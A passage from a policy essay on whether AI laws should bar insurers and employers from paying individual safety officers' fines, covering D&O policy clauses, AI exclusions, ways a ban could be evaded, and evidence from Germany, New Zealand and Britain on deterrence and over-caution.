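The insurer and the safety chief could still dispute whether the ban applies to the policy. Suppose California forbids insurers to pay individual fines under its AI law. The safety chief's employer has its offices in San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware. Under Coaction's form, whether a fine is insurable depends on the law of "any applicable jurisdiction most favorable to the Insured Persons". She could argue that this means Delaware law.

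*Murdock* would help her. Dole had its headquarters in California, and its insurer argued for California's stricter law. The court applied Delaware's, reasoning that a company's state of incorporation usually has the closest connection with its D&O policy. A Delaware court might therefore enforce cover that California had banned, but a California court probably would not, because courts rarely let a contract override a strong prohibition in their own state's law.

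Coaction's insurer could answer that the policy applies only "where legally permissible". But it might prefer to pay, since the generous clause is a selling point.

Arch's version also applies the law of a jurisdiction that allows the cover, but only for a short list of losses, such as punitive damages and the FCPA's civil penalties. An AI fine isn't on the list, so the safety chief couldn't use the clause to get it paid.

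A policy governed by English law would be a poor way to avoid an American ban. AIG's British form excludes cover "to the extent prohibited by law" and doesn't limit this to English law. Even if a court ignored the American ban, the insured person's claim might still fail under *Safeway*.

A legislature can reduce the problem by prohibiting the insurers it licenses from making the payment, whatever law governs the policy. A choice-of-law clause determines how a court reads a policy, but it doesn't protect a licensed insurer from the state's insurance regulator. A federal ban would go further by overriding the differences between state laws. Captives and offshore insurers would remain a problem.

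### How insurers are treating AI in late 2026

Insurers are removing AI coverage from many policies even though no law requires them to. Older policies often covered AI claims because they didn't mention AI. Insurers now want to make clear whether such claims are covered, and they exclude them more often than they expressly cover them, according to Fenwick.

The broadest well-known exclusion comes from W. R. Berkley, an American insurer. It is meant for D&O, professional liability and fiduciary policies, and it excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that it applies to AI used by "any person or entity", so it can apply even if the insured company used no AI itself. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite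 Risk Of AI Failures* notes that the exclusion also lists an insured person's statements and disclosures. The safety chief's report would fall under the exclusion on several grounds.

*The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026) also warns that courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so even a loose connection with AI could trigger an exclusion. But a definition of AI that covers predictive text and old office software may be too vague to enforce, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer. That argument would help a frontier developer little, because its models are AI under any definition.

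Most other exclusions are narrower. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, published three exclusions for general liability policies. They exclude various injuries and damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. A Hamilton Select professional liability policy excludes claims over the insured's own use of generative AI. Rough Notes reports that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also written terms that restrict AI cover.

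The general liability exclusions could matter a good deal to people injured by the developer's model, because the D&O policy may not cover their claims either.

It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover, because not every insurer has adopted the exclusions and a published form isn't necessarily in anyone's policy. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were removing AI cover faster than they were adding it. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but other accounts also suggest that cover is shrinking.

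Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's. Kenneally said most companies had not bought such a policy. This kind of policy would help the safety chief only if it covered individuals as well as the company, and it would pay her fine only if it also covered fines.

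Insurers that still cover AI companies are asking for more information, including evaluation results, records of bias tests and details of human oversight. In an interview with Help Net Security, Halbreich warns that an insurer may later treat a company's answers as guarantees and use them to deny a claim. If the safety chief's untrue test results went into the application, her colleagues might worry about their own cover, but Arch and Coaction both promise not to rescind the policy, and neither attributes one person's knowledge to another.

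Writers on D&O insurance have written more about the lawsuits that AI laws may cause than about who can pay the fines. Abrams wrote that SB 53's $1 million penalty could lead to further litigation, but didn't say whether insurance could cover the penalty. Hopkins, a lawyer who also wrote for *The D&O Diary*, argued that the EU AI Act's heavy penalties make robust D&O cover important. That advice is sensible for legal costs and lawsuits, but it doesn't mean that a D&O policy would pay the penalties. Most of these penalties fall on companies, and Arch's form covers the company's own liability only for securities claims.

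### Why an exclusion can cost her more than a ban

An AI exclusion and a cover ban can both leave the safety chief without insurance for her fine, but the exclusion can remove much more of her cover. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for all "Loss" from AI claims. Loss usually includes defence costs, and National Law Review's text of the exclusion makes no exception for them. A typical ban removes cover for the fine but not for defence costs.

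Suppose her employer is bankrupt and she has no other insurance. Under a ban on insuring fines, her D&O policy would pay the $600,000 in legal costs and the $20 million shareholder settlement, and she would owe $1 million. If the policy had Berkley's exclusion instead, she would owe all $21.6 million. She would probably have to declare bankruptcy and might never be able to afford a proper defence. The exclusion would also take away legal cover from an officer who had done nothing wrong.

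If the employer is solvent, it can still pay her fine from its own funds, provided she acted in good faith. The exclusion would then remove the insurance for the $20 million settlement, which the company may not pay, without making her bear the $1 million fine meant to deter her.

A Side A DIC policy can restore some of the lost coverage. Coaction's and AIG's policies do not follow the exclusions in the underlying policy, so if the primary insurer refused a claim because of an AI exclusion, either policy could drop down and pay, provided it had no AI exclusion of its own.

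Unlike a ban, an exclusion is also negotiable. The developer can refuse it, pay extra to remove it, or find another insurer at renewal. A frontier developer would have little choice but to do one of these, because almost everything it does involves developing AI, and a D&O policy with Berkley's exclusion would cover hardly any of its risks. If every insurer insisted on such a clause, the developer could still promise to pay its officers' legal costs itself. A legislature that wants safety officers to be able to defend themselves could require the developer to make that promise and to set money aside for it in case of bankruptcy.

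## How could a ban be evaded, and what would stop it?

Under a ban, the safety chief would still want someone else to pay her $1 million fine, and her employer might still want to pay it. They could disguise the payment as a bonus or send it through a company that the ban doesn't mention. They might not need to hide it. Since 2009, Germany has required some executives to bear part of a loss themselves, yet insurers there openly sell policies that cover that part.

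### Germany's compulsory deductible

The German rule came from a law on executive pay that parliament passed after the 2008 financial crisis. If a stock corporation buys D&O insurance for its management board, the policy must leave each member with a deductible of at least 10% of the loss. The policy can cap the deductible, but the cap must be at least one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay, according to Deutsche Rück's *Grundlagen der D&O-Versicherung* (2016).

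Suppose a board member with a fixed salary of €1 million carelessly costs her company €5 million. She must pay 10% of that, or €500,000, herself. If she costs it €50 million, 10% would be €5 million, but her policy can cap her share at €1.5 million, which is still roughly three years of her salary after tax.

The rule concerns compensation, not fines. Commercial Risk's *Standalone D&O best option for German board members* explains that it applies only when the company makes a claim against the executive. But its purpose is much the same as that of a ban on cover. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll* of a 2009 hearing, one of the bill's aims was to restore liability's effect on managers' behaviour.

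The law regulates the policy the company buys but doesn't mention policies executives buy for themselves. Before the bill passed, Heribert Hirte, a law professor, predicted in *Stellungnahme zum Fraktionsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Angemessenheit der Vorstandsvergütung (VorstAG)* (2009) that executives would insure the deductible separately and ask for higher pay to cover the premium. Nobody would be able to check whether they got the extra pay. The D&O Diary's *New German Statutory D&O Insurance Requirements* (2009) also warned that the rule could be circumvented.

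As predicted, several kinds of private cover for the deductible were on the market by 2016, as Deutsche Rück noted. Allianz offers one, although its ordinary D&O policy excludes fines. In its flyer for another, *Selbstbehalt Plus* (2023), VOV promises that executives will no longer pay the deductible out of their own pockets. Buyers choose how much cover they want without disclosing their salaries or filling in a questionnaire, and VOV makes no additional check of the risk.

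An insurer that asks so little can't charge careless executives more at the start, and Shavell expected insurance to weaken incentives in that situation. VOV maintains that its policy respects the law's aim because the policy has its own limit and doesn't use up the company's cover, but an executive with enough cover still pays none of the deductible.

### Did the German rule work anyway?

Some evidence suggests that it did. *Is Skin in the Game a Game Changer?*, by Lin, Officer and colleagues, compared listed German companies that had D&O insurance before the law with companies of similar size that the rule did not affect, namely Austrian companies and German ones without D&O insurance. Three of the four researchers also wrote the Canadian study of takeovers.

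When politicians first announced the plan in April 2009, shares in the affected companies beat the Austrian market by an average of 3.8% over five days, compared with 0.4% for the other group. In the four years after the law passed, the affected companies' value relative to their assets rose by about 13% compared with the others. Their share prices also became less volatile. The published version of the study, *Is skin in the game a game changer?* (2019), reports that these companies took fewer risks in their operations and accounts and made better takeovers.

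A 13% gain seems large for a deductible that applies only when a company claims against its own executives. The same law made executives wait four years instead of two before exercising new stock options, which could also have improved their decisions. That rule probably doesn't explain the gain, because Lin and colleagues found a similar one after excluding companies that paid executives in shares or options. But companies that choose to buy D&O insurance may differ from those that don't in ways that matching by size can't account for.

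The study didn't measure how many executives had bought private deductible cover, so it can't show whether that cover weakens the rule. Lin and colleagues argued that an insured executive would still have a reason to be careful, because mismanagement could raise her future premiums or restrict her cover. Also, few executives may have bought a policy. The German evidence therefore suggests that making executives bear part of a loss can change their behaviour, but not that it would if they all insured their part.

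### Stopping her from buying her own policy

An AI law could close the German gap by forbidding insurers to sell the cover and forbidding the safety chief to buy it or accept a payment from it. New Zealand's workplace safety law already does this. Hirte thought Germany's constitution would permit a ban on private deductible policies only where a court had convicted the executive of a crime. This objection is less likely to matter in the United States, where states already regulate which risks insurers may cover.

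At the same hearing, Tesarczyk objected in *Stellungnahme* that a compulsory deductible makes the company bear the risk that its executive can't pay. A ban on covering fines would put that risk on the state instead, which is easier to accept because a fine isn't meant to compensate the state for a loss.

Hirte would have avoided the insurance problem by disqualifying bad managers from running listed companies. No insurer can serve a disqualification for a manager. An employer could soften the blow with generous severance pay, but the safety chief would still lose her profession, at least for a time.

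### Offshore policies

A ban on sales is much harder to enforce against an insurer in another country. Many American states don't allow insurance against punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Insurers in Bermuda therefore sell "punitive wrap" policies, which pay punitive damages that a company's American insurer can't. The buyer makes the contract outside the United States, and disputes usually go to arbitration abroad, so an American judge may never rule on whether the cover is allowed.

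A Bermuda insurer could write a similar policy for individual penalties under an AI law. It would have little reason to fear a state's insurance regulator because it would have no American licence to lose.

The law would have to bind the people it can reach. If it made buying the policy an offence, a developer in California could not lawfully pay the premium, wherever the insurer was based. If it also made accepting a payout an offence, the safety chief could not lawfully claim on a policy she had bought herself. An auditor might notice a large premium in the developer's accounts, but a policy she paid for from a personal bank account would be much harder to find.

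### A captive insurer

A developer could also insure its people through a captive, which is an insurer it owns. Delaware amended section 145(g) in 2022 to make clear that companies can do this. The change helped companies that couldn't get ordinary D&O insurance or found it too expensive, and frontier developers may be in that position if AI exclusions spread.

When a captive insurer pays the safety chief's fine, the money ultimately comes from her employer. But the captive is legally a separate company, and Delaware law treats its payment as insurance, so a law that barred only "the employer" from paying might not apply. The words "directly or indirectly", which the American anti-bribery law uses, would probably cover the captive's payment. A drafter could remove the doubt by extending the ban to any company the employer owns, controls or funds.

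The drafter would also have to deal with fronting, which the Delaware amendment allows. An outside insurer issues the policy in its own name and the captive agrees to reimburse it, so the safety chief appears to have an ordinary policy. Fronting would not evade a ban that bound every insurer, but a ban that bound only employers would also have to cover the captive's agreement. Either ban would be easier to enforce than one on Bermuda policies, because the regulator can penalise the developer that owns the captive.

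### A bonus after the fine

Suppose the safety chief pays her $1 million fine in June, and the following March the board gives her a bonus for "exceptional leadership". At a 40% tax rate, the bonus would have to be about $1.7 million to repay her in full. A ban on indirect payment would forbid a bonus meant to repay the fine, but a prosecutor would have to prove that this was its purpose.

A legislature could make any promise of such a bonus void, so that she couldn't sue if the board changed its mind. That would make the promise less reliable, but even an unreliable promise can greatly weaken the fine's deterrent effect. In the earlier example, rerunning the tests costs her $50,000 and saves her $60,000 in expected fines. If she thinks there is an even chance that the board will repay her, the saving falls to $30,000 and she doesn't rerun them. She reruns them only if she thinks the chance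 of repayment is below one in six.

Sworn statements would probably prevent more evasion. The law could require the penalized person and a senior officer of the developer to swear that nobody had repaid her or promised to. They would have to repeat the statement each year for perhaps five years, because otherwise the board could repay her after she had signed. An officer who was merely careless about a test report might well refuse to commit perjury over a bonus, but one who had lied in the report might be more willing.

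The law could also require the developer to tell the regulator what she was paid before and after the fine, so that the regulator could ask about any unusual increase. But an extra $1.7 million might not look unusual at a company where senior staff can earn millions of dollars in shares. The law could presume that any large increase was a reimbursement unless the developer showed otherwise, but this would make it risky to promote her for good work.

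Regulators would still miss many hidden payments, so the penalty for making one would have to be several times the fine.

### Ordering the person to pay

A court can also deal with repayment when it imposes the fine. The Australian judge Mortimer tried to do this after fining Joseph Myles, the union official who organised the blockade. She ordered, in very broad terms, that the union "must not directly or indirectly indemnify" him, whether by agreement, by reimbursement "or howsoever otherwise".

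The High Court of Australia set the order aside in 2018 because it bound the union rather than the offender. The Fair Work Act lets a court order "a person to pay" a penalty for that person's own violation. Four of the five judges held that this includes an implied power to make the penalty effective, so a court can order the offender not to seek or accept repayment, which is called a personal payment order. The power doesn't extend to the union, because the union was not the person paying that penalty. Another section of the Act lets courts make "any order the court considers appropriate", but the judges read it as covering orders that prevent or repair harm, not ones that punish.

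The union argued that a personal payment order would increase the punishment beyond what parliament had allowed. The majority disagreed, since Myles's penalty would still be A$18,000 and the order would only ensure that he felt it. Justice Gageler dissented because he thought parliament had set the penalty for a violation and the courts had no mandate to make an offender feel it more. He also thought the order would be awkward to enforce, because the Act doesn't let courts imprison people for failing to pay a penalty, so it would be odd to imprison someone for letting a friend pay it.

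A personal payment order can still restrain a union that might pay the penalty for the offender. The order must carry a notice warning the offender that disobeying it can be punished as contempt of court, and a judge can have the same notice served on the union. After that, the union may not knowingly help the offender break the order. The majority accepted that tracing the money could be difficult, but expected most people to obey rather than risk contempt. If the regulator brings a contempt case, it can also obtain documents from the union.

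When the case returned to the lower court, the judges ordered Myles to pay personally and raised the union's fine from A$60,000 to A$111,000, according to a news report, *Federal Court imposes personal fine on CFMMEU organiser* (2018).

A Canadian court had earlier barred Bata Industries from reimbursing its directors, as a condition of the company's probation. The Ontario Court of Appeal struck out the condition because it was designed to punish and deter the directors, whereas probation was supposed to concern the company. An AI law could prevent both disputes by expressly letting courts bind the fined person and anyone likely to repay her.

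Personal payment orders are more flexible than a general ban because a judge can decide in each case whether an officer must pay her own fine. The judge could order a safety chief to pay if she ignored an obvious warning, but let the developer reimburse her if she followed her lawyers' advice. However, officers can't know in advance whether a judge will make the order, and an officer who expects her employer to repay her may take less care.

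### Investors, affiliates and friends

The order that the High Court allowed would stop Myles from taking the union's money, but not from taking anyone else's. Mortimer had refused to order him to pay from his own funds. Allsop, one of the appeal judges, worried about how far such orders could go, and whether a court could forbid a bank to lend an offender the money or his family to help.

A loan does little harm if the safety chief has to repay it, but the lender could later forgive it. An AI law could treat a forgiven loan as a payment and require her to include loans in her sworn statements.

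A frontier developer's investors could disguise a reimbursement by overpaying for a penalized employee's shares. Suppose she owns 10,000 shares in the company, which are worth $100 each but don't trade on any market. If an investor buys them for $200 each, she receives $1 million more than they are worth. The investor can say he paid that price because he expects the company to do well, which would be difficult to disprove.

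The FCA's ban already extends to affiliated companies, and an AI law could also cover anyone who pays at the employer's request or expects something from the employer in return. A regulator would still have to find evidence of the request. Forbidding payment by anyone would avoid that problem, but it would also criminalize parents who helped their daughter pay a fine. Most legislatures would probably accept some evasion instead.

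### Changing the settlement

The parties can also avoid a ban by changing who owes the money. Suppose a regulator plans to fine a company $5 million and its safety chief $1 million. The company offers to pay $7 million if the regulator drops the case against her. The regulator collects an extra $1 million without a trial, and she pays nothing. This doesn't break the ban, because there is no individual penalty to reimburse.

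The law could require a court to approve such a settlement, or require the regulator to publish its reasons for dropping an individual's penalty. But regulators often have good reasons to settle, such as weak evidence against the individual, and a judge may not be able to tell whether the regulator dropped the penalty for that reason or in exchange for a larger payment from the developer. Such a settlement also does less harm than a secret bonus, because the developer pays more and has a stronger reason to supervise its staff.

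Alternatively, the safety chief could agree to pay $1 million to people the model had harmed, as compensation rather than a fine. Most bans would let her insurer pay that. The SEC's standard settlement terms have long guarded against a version of this. A person who agrees to pay a civil penalty also agrees not to seek or accept reimbursement for it from any source, including insurance, even if the SEC later gives the money to investors. An AI regulator could use the same terms without waiting for a legislature to pass a ban. The terms work only if the payment is labeled a penalty in the settlement, so the regulator would have to insist on that too.

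### Pay agreed in advance

The hardest evasion to prevent is a higher salary. A developer could pay its safety chief more from the start to compensate her for the risk of fines. It would then pay her nothing extra after a fine, and her contract wouldn't have to mention fines. A legislature could prevent this only by controlling what developers pay their staff, and even then it couldn't tell how much of a salary was for risk and how much for skill.

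This route does the least harm because the extra salary, unlike reimbursement, doesn't depend on a fine. Even if the developer gave her the $1 million on her first day, a fine would still cost her $1 million. Being richer might make her less afraid of a fine, but she would also have more money for the state to collect.

Lin and colleagues found no significant rise in executives' pay at the affected German companies after the deductible became compulsory. Hirte's prediction could still be correct, because the premium for a deductible policy might be too small to show up in figures for a whole board's pay.

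Higher pay becomes a problem if an employee uses it to buy insurance that covers her fines, because the effect is then much the same as if her employer had insured her. A legislature that wants to preserve her incentive to comply should therefore focus on preventing such insurance rather than limiting her pay.

A ban would also have to distinguish a higher salary from pay that depends on a fine. For example, an employee's contract might promise her a $1 million severance payment if she leaves after a "regulatory event", which would in effect reimburse her for the fine. The law could allow extra pay if she would have received it even without being fined, and if the developer had fixed the amount in writing before the conduct that led to the fine.

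This test is easy to apply to a contract but harder to apply to later raises and promotions. After a fine, the developer could raise her salary by $400,000 a year and say that it had underestimated the risks of her job. She would recover the $1 million after tax in a little over four years. The regulator could compare her raise with those of colleagues who had not been fined, but if the developer had also promoted her, it could attribute the larger raise to the promotion.

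## Could a ban make people too cautious or drive them away?

A ban makes people pay their own fines, even if they were careful but unlucky, and everyone in a similar job faces that risk. Opponents argue that a safety officer facing it would demand more pay, order pointless checks, keep quiet about mistakes or turn the job down.

### What the risk costs her

Most people dislike risk, so the chance of a fine they can't insure against is worse for them than paying its average cost each year. Suppose the safety chief's house and savings are worth $1.2 million. She reruns her tests properly but still faces a 4% chance each year of a $1 million fine, partly because regulators and courts make mistakes. That averages $40,000 a year, but a single fine would take five-sixths of what she owns.

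Economists often assume that losing a given share of your wealth hurts equally however rich you are. If so, the extra pay x that would just persuade her to accept the risk, in millions of dollars, solves:

0.96 ln(1.2 + x) + 0.04 ln(0.2 + x) = ln(1.2)

The officer would need to be paid about $76,000 to bear the risk herself. An insurer that covered many officers could take on the same risk for $40,000 plus its running costs. Under a ban, the developer has to pay her the extra $36,000, and the state collects no more in fines.

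Some people would refuse the job even at the higher salary. The people most willing to take it might be rich, reckless or have little savings to lose, and none of these traits makes someone good at testing AI models.

### Caution at someone else's expense

The safety chief can also protect herself with her employer's money. Suppose another round of checks would delay a release at a cost of $500,000, prevent $100,000 of harm on average, and cut her chance of a fine from 4% to 2%. The checks cost more than the harm they prevent, but she orders them because they save her $20,000 on average and the developer pays for the delay. This excessive caution is called over-deterrence. If the developer paid her fines, it would compare the $20,000 with the $500,000 and tell her to skip the checks.

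A ban could also discourage someone who signs a developer's reports from admitting mistakes. Suppose she finds an error in a report she signed last month. If she tells the regulator, she has a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, compared with 10% if she says nothing. If she has to pay the fine herself, telling the regulator costs her $400,000 more on average. A law that relies on developers' reports should not discourage people so strongly from correcting them.

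The developer may also be able to influence who gets blamed. If the law lets it choose who signs, it could pick a junior manager who has no power to stop a release. After an accident, the developer could tell the regulator that she failed to pass on a warning. Even with a good defence, she might settle because she could lose her house.

### New Zealand's lenders

New Zealand tried a ban of this kind for directors and senior managers of consumer lenders. From December 2021, they had to exercise due diligence to ensure that their companies obeyed the consumer credit law. They weren't automatically liable if the company broke it, but they had to take reasonable steps to set up proper procedures and to find and fix any failings. The regulator, the Commerce Commission, wrote in *Due diligence duties for directors and senior managers* (2021) that it wanted to encourage a culture of compliance "from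 the top down".

A manager who neglected this duty could owe up to NZ$200,000 for each act or omission. The New Zealand Parliament's *Credit Contracts Legislation Amendment Act 2019* (2019) barred her company from indemnifying her for the penalty and barred anyone from selling her insurance against it. The ban was unusually harsh because it also applied to the cost of defending a case in which the court imposed a penalty.

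Lenders and borrowers soon complained, and in January 2022 the responsible minister asked the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) to investigate. MBIE's *Early implementation and impacts of 1 December 2021 credit law changes* (2022) found that lenders were turning down people who could afford their loans and asking intrusive questions about their spending. Every lender MBIE interviewed reported that applications took at least 50% longer to process. An industry group said its members had rejected borrowers with NZ$15 million in assets.

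Much of this went beyond what the rules required. Lenders could skip the full assessment when a borrower could obviously afford the loan, but many were reluctant to do so. Some checked living expenses two or three ways when one was enough. A few suggested that loans now needed approval from senior managers or directors. The main rules on affordability used the words "reasonable" or "reasonably" 20 times, and when a rule had several possible meanings, lenders tended to choose the one easiest to defend. MBIE concluded that lenders' excessive caution was due "at least in part" to the new liability and due diligence duties.

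The managers had incentives like those of the safety chief who orders needless checks. A manager could owe a penalty if her company's procedures let through too many bad loans, but not if they rejected too many good ones.

### How much of the caution came from the ban?

The duty began on the same day as detailed new rules on how lenders had to estimate a borrower's income and expenses. These rules alone would have made lending slower and stricter. They counted savings as an expense, for example, and could count a credit card twice.

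New mortgage lending in December 2021 was 30% lower than a year earlier, but interest rates had also risen sharply, and in November the central bank had tightened its limits on loans to people with small deposits. Lending to homeowners with larger deposits, whom those limits did not affect, is a better measure. It fell by 35.6% between November and February, compared with an average of 21.3% over the same months in the previous four years. This comparison removes the effect of the deposit limits and most of the usual summer slowdown, but not the effect of higher interest rates. Some people had probably also borrowed early to avoid the new rules.

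MBIE's *Summary* of the investigation called the effect on home lending "medium". The effect on personal loans and credit cards was larger, but officials had wanted lenders to be stricter with those.

The most dramatic figure is in a later review, MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024). One lender reported that its approval rate fell from an average of 33% in the year before the changes to 11% immediately afterwards. The fall can't be attributed to the duty alone, because other things changed at the same time. MBIE called personal liability only a "plausible explanation" for the caution and said its effect was hard to separate from that of the other rules.

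The same review considered keeping the duty but letting companies and insurers pay the penalties. This is the closest thing to evidence about the ban itself. MBIE thought the change was unlikely to make lenders much less conservative. Two lenders said they would feel "more comfortable" but would lend no more freely, because they also had their reputations to protect. Others doubted they could find affordable insurance. But one law firm suggested that cover might give managers the confidence to take a more balanced view of difficult cases.

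These answers are weak evidence. The consultation lasted four weeks and drew 37 submissions, and lenders who wanted to abolish the duty had little reason to praise a compromise that kept it. But if the answers are right, the ban did little harm because it made little difference, which weakens the case for a ban as well as the case against it. If managers fear for their reputations much more than for their savings, letting someone else pay their fines won't make them much less careful.

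A better test may now be possible. The government abolished the detailed affordability rules on 31 July 2024, but managers remained personally liable for almost two more years. If lenders stayed unusually cautious during that period, after allowing for changes in interest rates, liability would be a more likely cause. This test still couldn't separate the effect of the ban from that of the duty.

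### What New Zealand changed

The government first tried to fix the lending rules. Changes that took effect in July 2022 were meant to reduce unnecessary questions about living expenses, according to MBIE's *Review of December 2021 credit law changes*. The July 2022 changes did not alter the personal penalties.

The government that took office in 2023 wanted to go further, and in September 2024 it announced that directors and senior managers would no longer be personally liable in this way (MinterEllisonRuddWatts, *CCCFA reforms*, 2024). A cabinet paper, MBIE's *Financial services reforms* (2025), listed this change under the heading "Removing excessive penalties". The New Zealand Parliament's *Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) repealed the duty from 1 July 2026 and moved responsibility for consumer credit to a different regulator, the Financial Markets Authority.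 The authority supervises lenders through a licence and can order them to stop offering loans.

Managers can still be liable if they were "involved in a contravention", as Buddle Findlay's *Credit Contracts And Consumer Finance Amendment Bill Passes Its Third Reading* (2026) explained, and the old duty still applies to loans made before the repeal. A separate law gives the directors and New Zealand chief executives of banks and other deposit takers a personal due diligence duty, according to RBNZ's *Guidance Note Due Diligence Duty*. New Zealand therefore kept some personal duties, but decided that closer supervision of consumer lenders could achieve the same result as the repealed duty while causing less caution.

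FinCap, which supports the country's financial mentors, disagreed, saying that personal liability had probably made lenders take concerns about possible violations more seriously. The regulator, the Commerce Commission, also used the duty in *Kiwi Auto Finance Limited; Annu Kandola; Rohit Takyar*, where it sought penalties from two directors of a car finance company that admitted failing to follow the responsible lending rules. Both directors settled before the Commission filed the case.

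This history gives legislators writing AI laws a reason not to rush into repealing or copying the New Zealand law. Its replacement depends on a regulator that licenses lenders, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't license AI developers. Without that supervision, a legislature that dropped personal penalties would have less to put in their place.

### Do people refuse the jobs?

The evidence on recruitment is thinner than the evidence on caution. Some lenders told MBIE that lifting the ban on insurance and indemnities might help smaller companies attract directors and senior managers. Several lenders and a law firm expected abolishing the duty to have the same effect. Nobody gave figures for how many people had resigned or refused a post. Frontier developers can pay much more than a small finance company, but they have fewer suitable people to choose from.

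Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name the person responsible for each important part of the business. Regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation. The FCA's rules also forbid employers and insurers from paying its fines, so the regime is fairly close to what a ban in an AI law would create.

In the best-known case, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising one of his recruits. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. He kept his job for another three years. A fine of that size is painful but not ruinous for a bank's chief executive, whereas it would take most of what many compliance officers own.

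When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. They were answering their own supervisor, so they had a reason to answer favourably. British banks have also kept filling their senior posts, but this doesn't show who turned the posts down or how much extra pay those who accepted wanted.

Research on outside directors is a little more worrying for supporters of a ban. The Delaware ruling that exposed directors to more lawsuits and lowered their companies' value may also have made good directors harder to recruit, even though insurers could still cover those lawsuits.

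### A narrower ban

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by banning cover only for knowing or reckless violations. An officer is reckless if she realises there is a serious risk that her report is false and signs it anyway. Under this narrower ban, an honest officer would have little to fear and could insure herself against the regulator's mistakes.

But this would give up much of the benefit, because someone else could still pay the fine of an officer who carelessly failed to check. A compromise would extend the ban to gross negligence, such as certifying tests without looking at any of the results, but still let officers insure against smaller lapses.

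Smaller fines would also help. Suppose the law limited a fine for carelessness to half a year's pay, which for the safety chief is $200,000. At the same 4% risk, she would want only about $8,700 in extra pay, slightly more than the average cost of $8,000. The part of that pay that compensates for her dislike of risk would fall from $36,000 to $700, because losing a sixth of her wealth is much less frightening than losing five-sixths. A fine of about this size could still make her check reports, since just over $200,000 was enough in the earlier example where the regulator discovered a quarter of unchecked reports.

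New Zealand's maximum was also 200,000 (NZ$), and its lenders were still very cautious, possibly because the limit applied to each act or omission. A faulty procedure that affected hundreds of loans might therefore have led to several penalties. A limit for an AI law should apply to the total a person owes for one course of conduct. Otherwise, a daily fine like the one in the FRONTIER Act could add up to more than the limit within a week.

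A ban should also let insurers and employers cover legal costs. The safety chief's legal costs are $600,000, three times the smaller fine, and under New Zealand's ban a manager who lost her case had to pay such costs herself.

To keep the officer from hiding mistakes, the law could reduce the fine for anyone who reports one promptly. If the fine fell to $50,000, an officer who found an error in last month's report would expect to pay $25,000 if she admitted it and $100,000 if she kept quiet. The reduction shouldn't apply to someone who lied in the first place, because otherwise she could publish a false report, release the model and then confess to get the lower fine.

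Clear rules would also help. MBIE thought better drafting and guidance could reduce lenders' caution without weakening the penalties. An AI regulator could publish examples of adequate testing and promise not to fine officers who had followed them or who had honestly relied on legal advice. The second promise would protect the safety chief whose lawyers misread an emergency order.

### Other ways to make her careful

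A developer could hold back part of an employee's pay and cancel it if she broke the rules. If it held back $300,000 of her bonuses for five years, she would have a strong reason to check her reports without risking her house, and the state would not have to collect anything from her. But the developer might not want to cancel the pay, so the law would have to require it to do so and forbid it to replace the money, much as the SEC's rule on recovering executives' pay does. Deferred pay would therefore still need a ban on reimbursement, though this ban would frighten employees less.

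A regulator could instead bar her from similar jobs. New Zealand's 2019 law widened the courts' power to ban people from acting as lenders. Barring her works even if she has no savings, but it could still make people too cautious. A safety researcher in her thirties who had to leave the industry could lose far more than $1 million in future pay, and no insurer would make up the loss. A job ban is therefore better suited to deliberate lies than to a missed test log.

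The third option, which Mullin and Snyder generally preferred, is to fine only the company, but more heavily. This requires fines large enough to matter to the company. The largest penalty under New Zealand's credit law by November 2025 was NZ$3.64 million, according to the Commerce Commission's *Westpac NZ penalised $3.64 million for not being a responsible lender* (2025). Westpac, one of the country's biggest banks, could easily afford that.

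Small companies can also escape by going into liquidation. Trading Place, a door-to-door seller in Auckland, charged one customer NZ$5,499 for a television that a shop had recently advertised for NZ$899. The Commerce Commission sued it for breaking the credit law. Robinson (2026) recorded in *Commerce Commission v Trading Place Limited (in liquidation)* that the company's shareholders put it into liquidation five days after it received the papers. The liquidators took no part in the case. A penalty against a company that has stopped trading does little to deter the people who ran it, who may be free to start another.

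A frontier developer is unlikely to vanish over a $1 million fine, though it might after a disaster that cost more than it owned.

### Founders and safety staff

The same fine can be trivial for one person at an AI company and ruinous for another. A founder with $1 billion would want about $40,000 a year to accept the risk, while the safety chief would want $76,000. The fine would take a thousandth of the founder's wealth. A ban on cover would therefore do the least to change the behaviour of the founder, who is the person most likely to decide when a model comes out.

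In New Zealand, a consumer advocate told MBIE that lenders with more revenue could take risks that smaller ones could not, and shield their managers from penalties. Some lenders complained that the duty was harder on managers at small companies with fewer staff to help them comply.

Taking the same fraction of the founder's wealth would require a fine of more than $800 million, which few legislatures would consider for a false report. It would be more realistic to make the founder give up stock gained from the violation, or to ban the founder temporarily from running the company. A ban may matter more to a founder than money.

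The law should also put the duty on someone with the power to carry it out. If the chief executive can overrule the safety chief, fining only the safety chief mostly gives her a reason to leave, and the developer may replace her with someone less concerned about safety. A better rule would make the chief executive certify a model's release and limit the safety chief's liability to the accuracy of her own test results. She could then write down that the model wasn't ready, and she wouldn't risk a fine if the chief executive released it anyway.

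### When caution is the aim

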